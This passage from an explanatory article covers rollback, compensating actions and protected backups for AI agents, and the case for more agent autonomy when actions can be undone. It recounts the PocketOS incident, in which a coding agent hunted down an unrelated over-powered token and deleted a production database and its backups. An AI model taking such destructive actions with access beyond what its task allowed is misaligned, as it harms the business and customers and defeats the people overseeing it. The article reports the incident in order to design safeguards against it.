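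In one Git test, the standard command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the current branch and left the agent's commit in place. The colleague's file stayed on the disk. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent's changes, so a check that compared only the before and after states would have passed. The shop can avoid this by reversing a change only if the record still contains what the agent wrote.

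Other actions may have relied on the mistake. If the refund agent's unchecked note, "damage confirmed", led another agent to stop ordering from a supplier, deleting the note won't restart the orders. Someone has to follow the links in the log and review each later decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

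Many outside services offer no undo. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and records a compensating action for each change to a remote service. For a database, it saves the original rows before every update so that it can restore them. It rejects any call that it can't compensate, a rule that would stop an agent from sending email if applied strictly.

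Planarian's guarantee also holds only if nobody else is changing the data the agent can see, which wouldn't be true of an order database that employees and other runs use all day.

### What the agent remembers

An agent's context also needs updating after an undo. Suppose an employee cancels the $45 credit that the agent wrongly issued for an old kettle, then lets the same session continue. The context still contains the message "credit issued", so the agent may turn the customer away again.

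Erasing that part of the conversation, however, would return the agent to the state that led to the mistake, with nothing to make it choose differently. At the 8% error rate from the toaster replays, most second attempts would succeed, but retrying would not help an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

Planarian leaves the conversation in place and adds a note describing which state it has restored and what happened after that point last time. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the conversation and the environment to an earlier point, but supplies a separate memory of the failed attempts. In the shop, the note could read: "An employee canceled the $45 credit on A098. The cracked kettle is on A173." Any notes the agent keeps between sessions need the same correction.

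### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, and the hosting company, Railway, later published its own.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove website addresses, without realizing it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking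 for confirmation.

The volume also held its own backups, so they were lost too. The most recent copy Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane's team restored the old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company still had their records and was still billing them.

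Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its website, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted them at once. Crane says all of Railway's tokens had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. They agree that this token could do far more than its job required.

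The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the missing confirmation and the powerful token are better established because Crane and Railway both describe them.

Railway, which keeps disaster backups at another site, eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable". Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by 30 April both Crane and Railway were saying the data was back. Less than two weeks before the incident, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

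Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to its programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. Neither change would help if an agent erased the tables inside a database but left the volume in place. When a customer did that by accident, a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called it a very different scenario from the PocketOS case.

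### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup gives little protection against an agent that can delete it. If two copies each have an independent 1% chance of loss, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But if one credential can delete both, an agent with that credential is no less likely to destroy everything than if there were only one copy.

The shop should therefore keep at least one copy in a separate account, under a credential the agent can't find, and set it so that nobody can delete it for, say, 30 days. The backup program should be able to add new copies but not remove old ones. A read-only copy on the same disk isn't enough if the agent can delete the disk.

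The shop also has to practice restoring its backups. In October 2026, the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, lost its finished edit weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a Swedish newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the edit.

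TV4's account is better supported, though the broadcaster was investigating its own production. In both accounts, a backup had failed and the editors had to start again from the raw footage, which pushed the premiere into 2027. If an employee restored the order database to a spare server each month and looked up a few known orders, the shop would discover a broken backup before needing it.

### How well undo works in tests

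Several designs already build undo into an agent's software. *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting an agent act and having people check the result afterwards, with an undo command and limits on the possible damage. *POLAR* describes two later designs. SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions when it plans a task. STRATUS (2026) has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if a repair makes things worse.

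The software can be fast, and Cordon's median rollback took 4 milliseconds. Across 45 risky tasks, staging increased the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every approval was granted, including the wait for approval. Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion times in tests of system and database administration. But its prototype could compensate for remote changes only in SQL databases, where changes are easier to reverse than emails or payments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian still depends on compensating actions being available and succeeding.

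Without such software, agents are much worse at repairing their own mistakes. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in customer service, office and personal tasks. They restored the situation just after each error and had other agents carry on from there, 5,760 times in total. To recover fully, an agent had to fix the error and finish the task without damaging anything it had to protect. In the customer-service tests, it also had to tell the user about the error.

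The best of 12 models managed this 16% of the time without help. When the researchers described the error and how to repair it, the figure rose to 27%. Some errors could not be fixed, which lowers these rates. But even among 57 errors with a proven fix, there were 12 that no model fixed, with or without guidance.

Much of this did not show up in task scores. In tests based on everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. Some agents also fixed an error and later undid their own fix. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, so the strongest current models may do better. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 of 18 fixable customer-service errors. It still makes sense for the shop to have ordinary code carry out the compensating actions rather than rely on the agent to work them out.

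### Undo as a reason for more autonomy

The case for giving a reversible agent more freedom is partly arithmetic. With the shop's figures, a $2 review pays for itself when a mistake would cost at least $250. If the shop later notices a share $u$ of its mistakes and reverses each at a cost of $k$, the average loss from a mistake on a payment of $L$ falls to

$$u \times k + (1-u) \times L$$

Suppose the shop reverses 90% of mistakes, at a cost of $5 per reversal. The average loss per mistake then reaches $250 only for payments of about $2,455, so the shop could let the agent make much larger payments without review.

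One objection is that people who count on undo become careless. If employees checked the results less closely and reversed only half of the mistakes, the threshold would fall to $495. If the shop also accepted an agent that made twice as many mistakes, the threshold would fall to $245, slightly below where it started. It is unclear whether people behave this way, because the tests of Cordon, Planarian and *UndoBench* measured software and not the employees who would rely on it.

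The argument also fails for actions that nobody can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs, none containing an attack, through a gate that requests approval for risky actions. The gate would have made 1,904 requests, and saving earlier versions of private files removed only one of them. They didn't test other kinds of undo, which might remove more. But much of the work of agents that deal with customers involves messages, bookings and payments, which a file snapshot can't undo.

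Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command alone doesn't justify autonomy. The shop would also need to show that the command works, that the agent or an employee has the authority to use it, and that using it leaves later work intact. The shop could meet that standard fairly easily for case notes and unspent credits. For a refund to a card, it can do so only if the customer cooperates. It can't meet the standard for an email containing someone else's address, so it has to check that email before the agent sends it.
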